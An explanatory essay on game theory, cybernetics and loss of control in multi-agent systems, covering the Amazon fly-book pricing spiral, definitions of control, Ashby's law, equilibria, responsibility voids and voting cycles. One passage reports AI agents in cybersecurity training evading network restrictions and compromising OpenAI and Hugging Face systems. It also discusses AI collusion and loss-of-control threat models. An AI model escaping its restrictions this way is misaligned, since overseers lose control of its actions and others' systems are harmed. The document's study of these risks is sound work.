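# Game theory and the loss of human control over systems of many agents

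## What it means to be in control, and what a game is

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Cybernetics and control engineering study how a person, machine or organisation keeps something on course towards a goal. Both subjects apply when several people, firms, states or computer programs try to steer the same situation, which can lead to a result that none of them intended.

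A small, well-documented case occurred on Amazon in the spring of 2011, when a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each, and nearly $2.8 million the next day. Eisen explains the prices in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's. Some hours later, the other seller's software set its own price at 1.270589 times that new price. Each rule makes sense alone. The first seller presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the other seller. The second, Eisen guesses, had no copy, relied on a better reputation to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere. Together the rules multiplied both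 prices by about 1.268 a day, enough to take a $135 book past $23 million in 51 days. The price peaked on 18 April, and the next day the first seller's copy cost $106.23.

Neither seller chose to ask $23 million for a book, and neither was going to sell one at that price. Both had a reasonable goal and software that did what it was set up to do. When many players act on one another's choices, who still has control, meaning the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them? How does someone lose that ability, and what would restore it?

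### What control is

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. It must not be certain to happen anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling the sunrise. Faster-than-light travel does not qualify because physics forbids it, nor does winning the lottery without cheating, because nobody can do it reliably.

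They set no general threshold for "plausible" or "reliable" and leave the choice to whoever sets the goal. An engineer may want a machine to run 95% of the time, while a traveller may only want to arrive barring extraordinary circumstances. This is a weakness when people disagree about whether someone has lost control, because two observers with different standards can reach opposite answers from the same record. But a single threshold seems unlikely to suit both the engineer and the traveller.

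An *entity* is whoever sets the goals. It may be a person, a company, a loose community such as the world's mathematicians, or an AI that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way. Chin and colleagues do not require it to be conscious. An entity's *system* is whatever it uses to achieve its goals. Their running example is a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time at a reasonable cost. Its system consists of trucks, drivers, managers, routes and bonuses. Each driver is also an entity, with a smaller system made up of a truck and a plan for the journey. A system can therefore contain other entities, which causes much of the difficulty because a driver, unlike a gearbox, could decide to take the parcels home instead of delivering them.

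To be in control, the company needs four things, which Chin and colleagues call the aspects of control.

Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them. If a storm closes the road, a company can no longer deliver by truck that day. A company in control sends the load another way, delays it, or cancels it if the alternative costs too much. A company that can only repeat the original order has lost some control, even if all its trucks still run. Goals form a hierarchy, from daily operational goals through tactical and strategic ones up to ideals, and giving up a lower goal early enough often saves a higher one.

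Control also needs a working *control loop*, the repeated cycle of sensing the environment, deciding and intervening. Any of these steps can fail. A driver facing a low sun cannot see the road, a driver who sees ice may still decide not to slow down, and a driver who decides to brake may have brakes that don't work. The company runs its own, slower loop over the drivers. It cannot steer the vehicles itself, so it intervenes mostly through constraints and incentives, such as a schedule or a bonus for reaching a delivery target. The drivers still make the choices, but these measures change what they have reason to choose.

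The loop is of little use without *requisite variety*, meaning enough different responses, available quickly enough, to counter what the environment does. The term comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety can naturally be read as a game between a regulator and the disturbances it faces. The company can replace one crashed truck, but it has no response to an earthquake that stops most of its drivers. The number of disturbances matters as well as their size. An office that easily answers one freedom-of-information request may miss the legal deadline when a thousand arrive together. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). If an owner caps a heating system's power to save fuel, the room may go cold in a blizzard that the system could have handled at full power.

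The last aspect is *goal alignment*, the degree to which pursuing one goal helps achieve another. Aligned goals need not be identical. A driver's wish to learn the guitar is irrelevant to the company as long as the driver practises after work. Vertical alignment is between levels, and it fails when the driver steals the load. It can also fail when the company chooses a bad measure. If it pays a bonus for barcodes scanned at the customer's address, a driver can scan the code and keep the parcel. Horizontal alignment is between peers. Chin and colleagues describe a firm in which one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires to raise output. They put the two booksellers in the same category, as sub-entities of Amazon working against each other.

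Improving one aspect of control can damage another. If the company scripts its drivers' work more closely, their actions match its goals better on an ordinary day, but they have fewer ways to respond when something unusual happens. If it ties their pay tightly to the number of parcels they deliver, they may form a union to regain some freedom, which managers would see as a new source of misalignment.

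### Whose control, and at what level

Chin and colleagues also state the definition compactly. Let f(g, s) be "yes" if the system s can reliably achieve the plausible goal g, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control *of a particular goal* g if f(g, s) is "yes" for some system s available to it. It is in control without qualification if it only chooses pairs of goals and systems that give "yes". An entity can thus be in control of one goal and not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other.

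So a statement that someone "has lost control" is incomplete until it specifies the entity and the level. The driver who sells the stolen load has control of those goods, and the company does not. A company that sends a replacement after a crash has lost control of one truck but kept control of delivery. Some of the *Titanic*'s passengers lost control over when they would reach New York and with what luggage, but still achieved the more important goal of getting there alive.

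The same analysis applies to individuals, coordinated groups, and humanity as a whole. An individual is the smallest entity and contains no others. A coordinated group, which can be anything from a small firm to the international system, consists of people or smaller groups whose goals may drift away from its own. Humanity as a whole has no central authority and nobody designed a control loop for it, but it sometimes behaves as if it had one. For example, people detected that the ozone layer was thinning and agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer gradually began to recover. Humanity can lose control without any single event causing it, through the combined effect of many delegations that each made sense locally. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this process gradual disempowerment.

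One entity can also lose control without another gaining it. In 2025 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses used through programming interfaces. Chin and colleagues point out that a failure at one such supplier could hit many client firms at the same time. Those firms would lose control without anyone else gaining it.

### Control over AI systems

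Most official definitions of "loss of control" are narrower and refer to people losing control of an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), makes the last condition stricter by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

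The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses more practical wording. In its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), control is lost when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The panel had in mind an incident described on its summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. According to the Hindustan Times, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the phrase in the same sense at a conference in November, saying that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure.

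These definitions and the one by Chin and colleagues lead to different conclusions about the same facts. Either bookseller could have switched off the pricing software at any moment, so nobody lost control under the UN panel's wording. Under the broader definition, both sellers lost control of the goal of selling the book, at least until someone looked at the price. The OpenAI incident counts as a loss of control under both.

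The better definition depends on the purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 safety report's definition because it limits emergency planning to catastrophic cases, and emergency planners need a high threshold. The broad definition is less suitable here because it counts a missed train as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues use this example themselves and accept the implication. For studying interaction, however, the narrow definitions leave out too much, including situations in which every machine obeys its owner and the owners still fail to get what they want.

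The 2025 safety report comes closer when it distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. In *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to allow or incentivise meaningful oversight. According to the report, researchers had paid most attention to unintended active loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the distinction and gives competitive pressure as one reason people delegate decisions in the passive case. Competitive pressure is a relation between firms, so examining a single AI system, however thoroughly, would not reveal it.

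### Whether anyone can control a society

Some social theorists would reject this vocabulary. Chin and colleagues take up the version of Watson and Brezovec, who build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. On this view, a political system or a public debate continually reproduces itself according to its own logic. An outsider can disturb ("perturb") the system but cannot instruct it, because its own logic determines how it responds. Watson and Brezovec conclude that control over such systems is a fantasy. They recommend "attunement", which means observing how the system works and then shaping conditions in ways its logic can incorporate.

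Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks much like what they mean by control. The delivery company watches its drivers, adjusts schedules and bonuses, and lets them respond, rather than commanding each turn of the wheel. If that reliably gets the parcels delivered, the company is in control, imperfectly but meaningfully. They add that without a word like "control", we could not distinguish an institution that can still steer towards its goals from one that no longer can.

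This reply seems right about the word "control", but it doesn't settle how often shaping the conditions of a large society reliably produces the intended result. A company with a few hundred drivers can try a bonus, see what happens and try another. A government has a harder task when it changes the conditions for millions of people, many of whom are watching it and planning around it. The sceptics may be right about many such cases even if they are wrong in general.

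### What a game is

The framework also does not cover people who plan around whoever is trying to steer them. The environment that Chin and colleagues describe sends disturbances such as blizzards, road closures and floods of requests. These do not react to what a company does, whereas a rival delivery company may well cut its prices because the first company has cut its own. In their section on further work, Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the environment contains other entities, which may react differently depending on what the first entity does, and that its decisions should take this into account. They leave the resulting "game-theoretic situations" for later research. Their formula f(g, s) has no separate term for the choices of others, which enter only through the question of whether s is good enough, as the weather does.

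In game theory, a *game* consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A *player* is anyone, human or machine, whose choices affect the outcome. A *strategy* is a complete plan of action, which can be a single move or a rule for responding to others, such as "charge 0.9983 times the other seller's price". A *payoff* is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome.

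Suppose two drivers of the delivery company each carry half of a customer's order and must meet at a depot to combine the loads. They cannot call each other. Meeting at the north depot saves each driver three hours, meeting at the south depot saves each driver two, and going to different depots saves nothing. In each cell of the table, the first number is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

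| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes north** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes south** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against what the others are doing. If B goes north, A's best response is to go north, which gives A 3 instead of 0. If B goes south, A's best response is to go south, which gives A 2 instead of 0. The same holds for B. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. For two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the pair of strategies (a, b) is an equilibrium if u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for each of the first player's alternatives a′, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for each of the second player's alternatives b′.

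Both drivers going north is an equilibrium, and so is both going south. Going south is worse for both, but neither driver can fix this alone, because a driver who switches to the north depot won't find the other one there. Calling an outcome an equilibrium therefore means that it is stable once the players reach it, not that it is good for them.

There is a third equilibrium, in which the drivers choose at random. If A goes north with probability 2/5, B expects to save 3 × 2/5 = 6/5 hours by going north and 2 × 3/5 = 6/5 hours by going south, so B has no reason to prefer either depot. The same holds for A if B goes north with probability 2/5. Each driver then saves 1.2 hours on average, less than if they agreed on either depot, and they miss each other 48% of the time. Neither driver meets the standard of control, because neither can reliably achieve the goal, even though it is attainable,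 both want exactly the same thing, and each has a working truck and sound judgement.

The booksellers' prices, by contrast, could not settle at any level above zero, because their two rules together multiplied the prices by more than one each round. Nor was $23 million an equilibrium in Nash's sense, assuming that each seller wanted to make a sale, because either could have done better by changing only their own price to one that somebody would pay. So the spiral could end as soon as one seller noticed it and acted. Noticing is not enough in the south equilibrium, since both drivers may understand that the north depot is better and still have no reason to move first.

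Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of AI agents into three types, according to the agents' goals and what people want from the group. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, like the two drivers at different depots. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ, and it includes military confrontation and extortion. *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, as when competing sellers' pricing programs keep prices high together. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. One of them, destabilising dynamics, covers systems that adapt to one another and produce dangerous feedback loops, much like the trade in fly books.

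Comparing the failure modes with the four aspects of control shows that aligning goals protects control less than one might hope. The drivers have exactly the same goal and can still fail to meet. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that AI agents that are each faithful to their own users will not prevent conflict between users whose interests diverge. In collusion, the close fit between the sellers' goals is itself the problem, and the customers, who take no part in the conversation, lose control.

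## Control when others are choosing too

When other players are also choosing, the claim that a player can achieve her goal may be strong or weak. Let G be her goal, the set of outcomes she would count as success. Let s be her strategy, t the combination of everyone else's strategies, and o(s, t) the outcome.

The strongest claim is that the player can *force* G, meaning that some strategy s works whatever the others do, so that o(s, t) is in G for every t. A weaker claim is that the player has a suitable reply to each thing the others may do, meaning that for every t there is an s, which may depend on t, such that o(s, t) is in G. *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) defined both properties for groups of players trying to secure certain payoffs, and named them alpha-effectiveness and beta-effectiveness. The definitions differ only in the order of "there is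 an s" and "for every t", but the difference matters in practice because a player who can force G doesn't need to know what the others are doing, while a player who only has replies must find out in time to use them. For example, a goalkeeper who can reach both corners has a reply to every penalty, but still lets many in because the dive has to start before the direction of the ball is clear.

A player who cannot find out the others' moves in time may still be able to guarantee that the outcome is in G with probability at least p, whatever the others do, by choosing a strategy at random with fixed odds. If the player has n strategies and, for each move the others could make, at least one of the n puts the outcome in G, then choosing evenly among them guarantees a p of at least 1/n. If no strategy works against some move, the player cannot guarantee any probability above zero, because the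 others may make that move.

The weakest claim is that the player will get G because the others predictably follow their own interests. They could defeat the player's strategy, but have no reason to. Most control inside organisations works this way, including the delivery company's control over drivers who work for a bonus. Engineers and economists also usually mean this when they write about controlling a network of people through information and incentives, as Zhu and Başar (2024) do in *Revisiting Game-Theoretic Control in Socio-Technical Networks*.

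The definition by Chin and colleagues requires only that an entity achieve its goals "reliably", so it covers more than forcing. A player who can force G meets any standard of reliability, while one who depends on other people's interests meets it only as far as their behaviour can be reliably predicted. The definition is stricter than forcing in one respect, because it excludes goals that are certain to happen anyway, whereas every player can trivially force the set of all possible outcomes.

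### Ashby's table

Ross Ashby (1956), in *Requisite Variety*, introduces requisite variety with a game between two players, D and R, who use a table of letters. D picks a row, R sees which one and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. Ashby later explains that D stands for a disturbance and R for a regulator.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
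| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

Each letter appears once in every row and once in every column. If R wants a, R can always get it by answering row 1 with Y, row 2 with X and row 3 with Z. R can get b or c just as reliably with different answers, so Ashby concludes that R has complete control of the outcome. R has no control over D, who can still pick any row. This supports Chin and colleagues' choice to define control by the goals an entity achieves rather than by its command over something else.

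No single column forces a, because every column also contains b and c. But every row contains a, and R sees the row before choosing a column, so R can follow the rule "Y after 1, X after 2, Z after 3". When R moves second, that whole rule counts as one strategy. It produces a whatever D does, so R can force a.

The table also shows why variety matters. If R loses column Z, D can pick row 3 and R can get only c or b. If R has only column X, D decides the outcome. Ashby's general law applies to any table in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. Each column then gives a particular outcome for only one row, so three columns can give that outcome for at most three rows. R therefore cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below the number of rows divided by the number of columns. A regulator with three responses to twelve disturbances must accept at least four different outcomes.

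Now suppose that both players move at the same time and D wants to prevent a. R chooses X, Y and Z with probabilities x, y and z. The chance of getting a is y if D picks row 1, x if D picks row 2, and z if D picks row 3. These add up to one, so the smallest is at most 1/3, and D may well pick the row where the chance is smallest. R can guarantee a 1/3 chance of a by choosing evenly among the columns, but can't guarantee more. Even knowing the odds with which D chooses doesn't help R if D picks rows evenly, because every column then gives a 1/3 chance of a, and R would have to see D's actual move to do better.

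In this version, R cannot guarantee a, and D cannot rule it out because every row contains an a that R may happen to hit. If they took turns and each saw the other's moves, either R could guarantee a or D could rule it out, since one player can always force a win in a finite win-or-lose game of that kind. When they move simultaneously, one side may lose control without the other gaining it.

D's interests matter as well. If D also wants a and the two can talk beforehand, they can agree on row 1 and column Y and get a every time. R would need only one column, because D could pick the row to match. If they share the goal but cannot talk, nothing singles out one of the three combinations that give a. If each then chooses at random with equal odds, they get a one time in three, as often as R does against an opponent.

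D may also not care about the letters. If D chooses row 2 because it is the cheapest, R can play X and get a every day. An observer who looked only at the results could not tell R from a regulator who sees D's move. The difference would appear if row 3 became cheaper, because R would still play X and would get c.

R has three columns in each of these cases, but it gets outcome *a* every time in some and one time in three in others. So variety alone doesn't determine who is in control. It limits what a regulator can do, and how close R comes to that limit depends on R's information and the other side's interests.

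### What a group can force

Neither of the two drivers who must meet at a depot can force a meeting alone, but together they can by both going north. A group may be able to force what none of its members can, and game theorists describe this with an *effectivity function*, which lists for each group the sets of outcomes to which it can confine the result. Moulin and Peleg studied these functions for voting committees in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982).

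The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses the Council of the European Economic Community as a real example. From 1958 to 1973, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. An act proposed by the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. No country could pass an act alone, but France, Germany and Italy could do so together. A group's power also depended on its goal. France and Belgium together had six votes, which was too few to pass an act but enough to block one, because the other four countries had only 11.

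Marc Pauly's *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) turns this kind of ability into a formal logic, in which the formula [C]φ means that the group C can guarantee that φ is true, whatever everyone outside C does. Pauly starts with groups because a list of what each agent can do alone leaves out what happens when they act at once. If agent 1 can bring about one state of the world and agent 2 another, the list does not show which state results when both try. Alternating-time temporal logic, by the computer scientists Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, adds time. It can express that a group has a strategy to bring a condition about eventually, or to keep it true from now on, which is closer to what a company means by staying in control of its deliveries.

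In any game of this kind, if one group can force G, the players outside it cannot force the opposite. If two groups with no members in common can force G and H respectively, together they can force both at once. Having replies is different, because two players who want opposite outcomes can both have them. In Ashby's table, for every row, R can choose a column that produces a, and for every column, D can choose a row that prevents it, so whoever chooses second, having seen the other's move, gets the outcome they want.

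A group may be unable to guarantee a result that it could achieve if it knew its opponent's strategy, even when its members can randomise. In an example of Aumann's, two players act together against an outsider, and each side chooses left or right. If both sides choose left, the first member of the pair gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both choose right, the first loses 1 and the second gains 1. If the sides differ, both members get zero. The pair wants neither member to lose on average. They can achieve this if they know what the outsider will do, or even just the odds, but no fixed strategy achieves it against everything the outsider might do. If they choose left with probability p, the second member loses p on average when the outsider chooses left, and the first loses 1 − p on average when the outsider chooses right. At least one of these losses is always above zero. A group is vulnerable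 in this way because it has several payoffs to protect and an opponent can choose which member to hurt. A single player has only one payoff to protect, and Aumann notes that in a two-player game the difference between the two kinds of effectiveness disappears once players may randomise and care about their average payoff.

### When a group is an entity

The formula [C]φ can be true of any set of players, including people who have never met. In most democracies, voters over forty could probably decide the next election by all backing the same candidate. They still aren't an entity in Chin and colleagues' sense, because they have no way of setting a goal together. In that account, a collective can set goals through a hierarchy or some other shared method, and being unable to "come together" to choose goals is one way of losing control.

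Two imaginary ballots, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show what a group with enough votes lacks when it is only a set of countries. The six countries must decide how many million euros to spend on protecting their borders. Each names an amount without knowing the others' choices, and an amount needs 12 votes to win. The countries want different amounts, but each prefers any agreement to none.

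| | Votes | First ballot | Second ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 5 million | 5 million |
| Germany | 4 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Italy | 4 | 10 million | 10 million |
| Belgium | 2 | 5 million | 5 million |
| Netherlands | 2 | 5 million | 10 million |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5 million | 5 million |

Both ballots ended without a decision, the result all six like least. On the first, five million got nine votes, and either Italy or Germany could have brought it to 13 by switching. On the second, five million got seven, and none of the six could have brought any amount to 12 by switching alone, so the second ballot is a Nash equilibrium.

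France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands have 12 votes between them, and five million is acceptable to all four, so they could have forced it on either ballot. To do so, they would need to agree on five million as their common goal, let each member know how to vote, and trust one another to do it. The four might reasonably count as an entity for this vote if they meet beforehand and have some reason to keep their word, but not if they just post their ballots separately. There is no sharp line between the two cases, and a group can be an entity for one decision and not for the next.

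### Control, power, influence and responsibility

A player has *influence* if, for some combination of the others' choices, changing its own choice would change the outcome. Luxembourg's vote gave it no influence on Commission proposals. The other five countries each had an even number of votes, so their votes could never add up to 11, the only total that Luxembourg's one vote would have raised to the required 12. On other proposals the treaty also required the support of four states, so Luxembourg's vote could change the outcome, for instance by joining those of France, Germany and Italy.

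*Power* is the range of outcomes that a player or group could force, whether or not anyone wants them. Control is always relative to a goal that somebody has set. The voters over forty have power but no control. When D always picks the cheapest row, R has control without power, because R reliably gets outcome a but can't force it.

Nobody chose the deadlock on the first ballot. Italy had influence, and it had a reply to the others' votes that would have produced an agreement. But it did not control whether they reached one, because it voted without knowing which reply was right. "Italy could have prevented the deadlock" is true with hindsight, but much weaker than "Italy could have forced an agreement". On the second ballot, no country could have prevented the deadlock alone, even with hindsight, although several groups of countries could have.

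*Responsibility* concerns what people have already done. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees (2018) hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if three conditions are met. First, the person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong. Second, the person's action must have contributed to the result, meaning that it was part of a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without the action. Third, the person must have had a reasonable alternative with a lower probability of contributing.

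On the second ballot, Italy and Germany both voted for something other than five million. Their combined votes were enough to defeat it, since the other countries had only nine votes, but neither country's votes were enough by themselves. Each therefore contributed to the defeat, and could have avoided doing so by voting for five million. If we assume, as Braham and van Hees do for simplicity, that all the alternatives were reasonable, both countries are responsible for the defeat, though neither could have prevented it alone. This seems right. Otherwise any two people could escape blame for a joint act by each pointing out that it would have happened even if they alone had changed their minds.

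Braham and van Hees also give an example of people who could have prevented an outcome but aren't responsible for it. Two friends have arranged to meet but forgot to say where. They go to different places, one to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central, which were equally likely. Either friend could have prevented the failure by going to the other place. They aren't responsible because neither had a choice that was less likely to lead to it. The drivers in the earlier example would not have this excuse if each had good reason to expect the other at the north depot, which saves more time, because a driver who went south anyway would have passed over the safer choice. So being able to prevent an outcome is neither necessary nor sufficient for being responsible for it.

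### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

The missed meeting is a *responsibility void*, an outcome for which no individual is responsible. The best-known supposed case comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In the version used in *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021), a committee of three decides whether to interview a candidate. It votes by majority on her research, teaching and administration, and invites her if she passes all three. One member thinks she fails on research only, another on teaching only, and the third on administration only. She passes each criterion by two votes to one, so the committee invites a candidate whom every member thought it should reject. Pettit argues that if the decision turns out badly, no member can be held responsible for it.

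Braham and van Hees answered this in *Responsibility Voids* (2011). A member who wanted to avoid the invitation could have voted no on all three criteria. Nobody did, so all three are responsible, as long as it is acceptable to vote against one's honest opinion. If a rule or a moral duty forbids it, the void remains, and they call it a *normative* void because the prohibition creates it. They also recognise *epistemic* voids, in which everyone justifiably but falsely believes that their actions cannot lead to the bad outcome. They argued that both kinds arise only in rather special circumstances, and that voids therefore matter less for institutions than philosophers had supposed.

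In 2018 they accepted that this reassurance works for committees but is not very convincing elsewhere. A missed meeting is a normal part of life, but they also cite the economist Samuel Bowles's account of a coordination problem among Indian sharecroppers, which Bowles considers one source of the sharecroppers' poverty. The later paper also proves a theorem about decision procedures with at least three possible outcomes. Suppose such a procedure never produces a void and never *fragments* responsibility, so that everyone who is responsible for any feature of an outcome is responsible for the same features. Then the procedure has a dictator, a single player who can force any possible outcome.

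Fragmentation is common in elections. George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire in 2000, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes than he did. On Braham and van Hees's account, Bush's voters were responsible for every feature of that result, while Gore's voters were responsible only for Nader's defeat. Nader's voters were responsible for Bush's victory, which most of them did not want, because they could have made it less likely by voting for Gore. Braham and van Hees would still prefer fragmentation to voids or a dictator.

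The theorem shows that any procedure without a dictator can produce a void or fragmentation on some occasion, but not how often. Braham and van Hees give an example with three players, in which x wins if anyone picks it, y wins if someone picks it and nobody picks x, and z wins only if all three pick it. If each player is certain that the others will pick z, and all pick it, they are all responsible for the same features and there is no void. The theorem also counts every possible grouping of outcomes as a feature for which someone should be responsible, including features nobody cares about, although Braham and van Hees note that their proof does not need all of them.

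Duijf and Van De Putte examine how far the 2011 answer extends. They confirm that Pettit's committee cannot produce a void if members may vote untruthfully, and they prove the same for every *monotonic* procedure of this type. A procedure for a yes-or-no decision is monotonic if an extra yes vote on a criterion never changes the decision from yes to no. The safest vote for a member who opposes the decision is then always no on every criterion. If the decision goes through, at least one member did not vote that way.

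They also show that voids can arise under other procedures even when untruthful voting is allowed. Suppose a committee judges candidates on teaching and research. It invites those who pass on both, rejects those who fail on both, and discusses those who pass on only one in a long meeting that everybody would like to avoid. A no on teaching avoids the meeting if the candidate fails on research, and causes it if she passes, so no way of voting is at least as safe as another in every case. If members are responsible only when they passed over a vote that was never worse and sometimes better, nobody is ever responsible for the meeting. Whether a void can occur therefore depends partly on the voting rule, which an institution can change.

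Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, reach a result similar to the 2018 theorem. When everyone can see all earlier moves, every outcome of a procedure has a responsible individual if and only if the procedure is what they call an elected dictatorship, in which the group's moves may decide who gets the final say, but someone must get it. When players lack some of that information, this equivalence no longer holds, and the class of procedures without responsibility gaps falls strictly between two variants of elected dictatorship.

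A dictator in these theorems can force any outcome on the list, which no ruler of a country can do. Ashby disputed the common claim that Hitler had total control over Germany, arguing that, as a regulator, Hitler had only the capacity of one man. A ruler needs other people to sense, decide and act, and they make their own choices. Formally putting one person in charge may therefore make it clear whom to blame without giving that person much control over what happens.

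Some philosophers doubt that voids leave anything unexplained. Szigeti argues in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* that a careful account of what each individual did leaves no deficit for the group to make up. Kiener addresses a related worry in *AI and Responsibility*, that nobody is responsible for harm done by AI systems because nobody controls or understands them well enough. He argues that such cases contain an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

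The void may disappear if the game includes an earlier stage. The two friends had no better choice on the day, but they had forgotten to agree on a place, and either could have phoned the day before. Likewise, each seller of the $23 million book on Amazon had earlier chosen a pricing rule with no upper limit.

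## How a group comes to have goals that no member set

A group has to agree on a goal before it can reliably achieve it, and the six countries voting on border spending failed to agree. When a group does reach a decision, its goal may still depend more on the order of the votes than on what its members want, and some groups acquire goals without voting.

### Cycles and the power to order the votes

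Suppose the delivery company has three directors and can afford one project next year: electric trucks, a new depot or higher wages.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | trucks | depot | wages |
| Ben | depot | wages | trucks |
| Chloe | wages | trucks | depot |

Ana and Chloe prefer trucks to the depot, Ana and Ben prefer the depot to wages, and Ben and Chloe prefer wages to trucks. Whichever project the board picks, two of the three directors prefer the same alternative to it. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. The board as a whole has no clear ranking of the projects, even though each director does.

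Boards often vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. Here the option held back until the second vote always wins:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot or wages | depot | depot or trucks | trucks |
| wages or trucks | wages | wages or depot | depot |
| trucks or depot | trucks | trucks or wages | wages |

A chair who knows the rankings can therefore obtain any of the three results without casting a vote or breaking a rule.

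The directors may anticipate this. If the chair holds back trucks, Ben can work out that the depot would lose to trucks in the second vote and that wages would beat them. Trucks are his last choice, so he votes for wages in the first round although he prefers the depot, and wages win. But a chair who expects all three directors to look ahead can hold back the depot instead. Wages would lose to the depot in the second vote, so the first vote is in effect a choice between trucks and the depot, and trucks win. The chair can still get any of the three results by changing the order of the votes. But the directors could vote otherwise, so the chair controls the result only as far as the chair can predict their votes.

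Majority preferences can also run in a circle when there are more than three options. McKelvey's *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) proves a theorem about policies that differ along two or more dimensions, such as spending on trucks and spending on wages. Each voter has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it, and a majority decides between two proposals at a time. If every policy can be beaten by some other, then a chain of proposals leads from any policy to any other, with each proposal beating the one before it. Unbeatable policies are rare. With three voters and two dimensions, one exists only if the three ideal policies lie on a straight line.

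*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) later relaxed the assumption about distance. It requires only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Votes can then lead to virtually any policy, including some that are worse for every voter than another available policy. For example, suppose the directors are dividing €90,000 of profit among themselves. Each cares only about their own share, and a proposal may leave some of the money unspent.

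| Proposal (thousands of euros) | Ana | Ben | Chloe | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First change | 40 | 40 | 0 | Ana, Ben |
| Second change | 0 | 45 | 10 | Ben, Chloe |
| Third change | 5 | 0 | 15 | Ana, Chloe |

Each change has a majority, and after three of them all the directors have less than they started with.

### Why most boards do not wander like this

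Cycles disappear when the options can be placed on a line so that each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite on either side. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. If one director wants to buy 10 trucks, another 20 and the third 40, then 20 beats any smaller number with the votes of the second and third directors, and any larger number with the votes of the first and second. The middle voter's favourite wins whatever order the votes are taken in. The three projects cannot be lined up in this way, because each is some director's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle option last.

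Rules can also restrict what comes to a vote. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) considered voting on one dimension at a time. Suppose Ana wants no extra spending, Ben wants €6 million for trucks and nothing for wages, and Chloe wants €6 million for wages and nothing for trucks. In separate votes, two of the three directors oppose any spending on trucks, and two oppose any spending on wages. Both budgets end at zero, and no further vote on either budget alone will change that. But if Ben and Chloe each prefer plans closer to their own ideal, both would rather spend €2 million on each purpose. The rule makes the outcome stable by keeping that deal off the agenda, so whoever wrote the rule had some of the chair's power.

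Even a chair who can set any agenda has less power than McKelvey's theorem suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, show that majority votes move a policy towards the centre of the voters' ideals much more easily than away from it, and conclude that plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. McKelvey's chain of proposals exists, but it may be long, and board members are likely to question what the chair is doing after a dozen strange votes.

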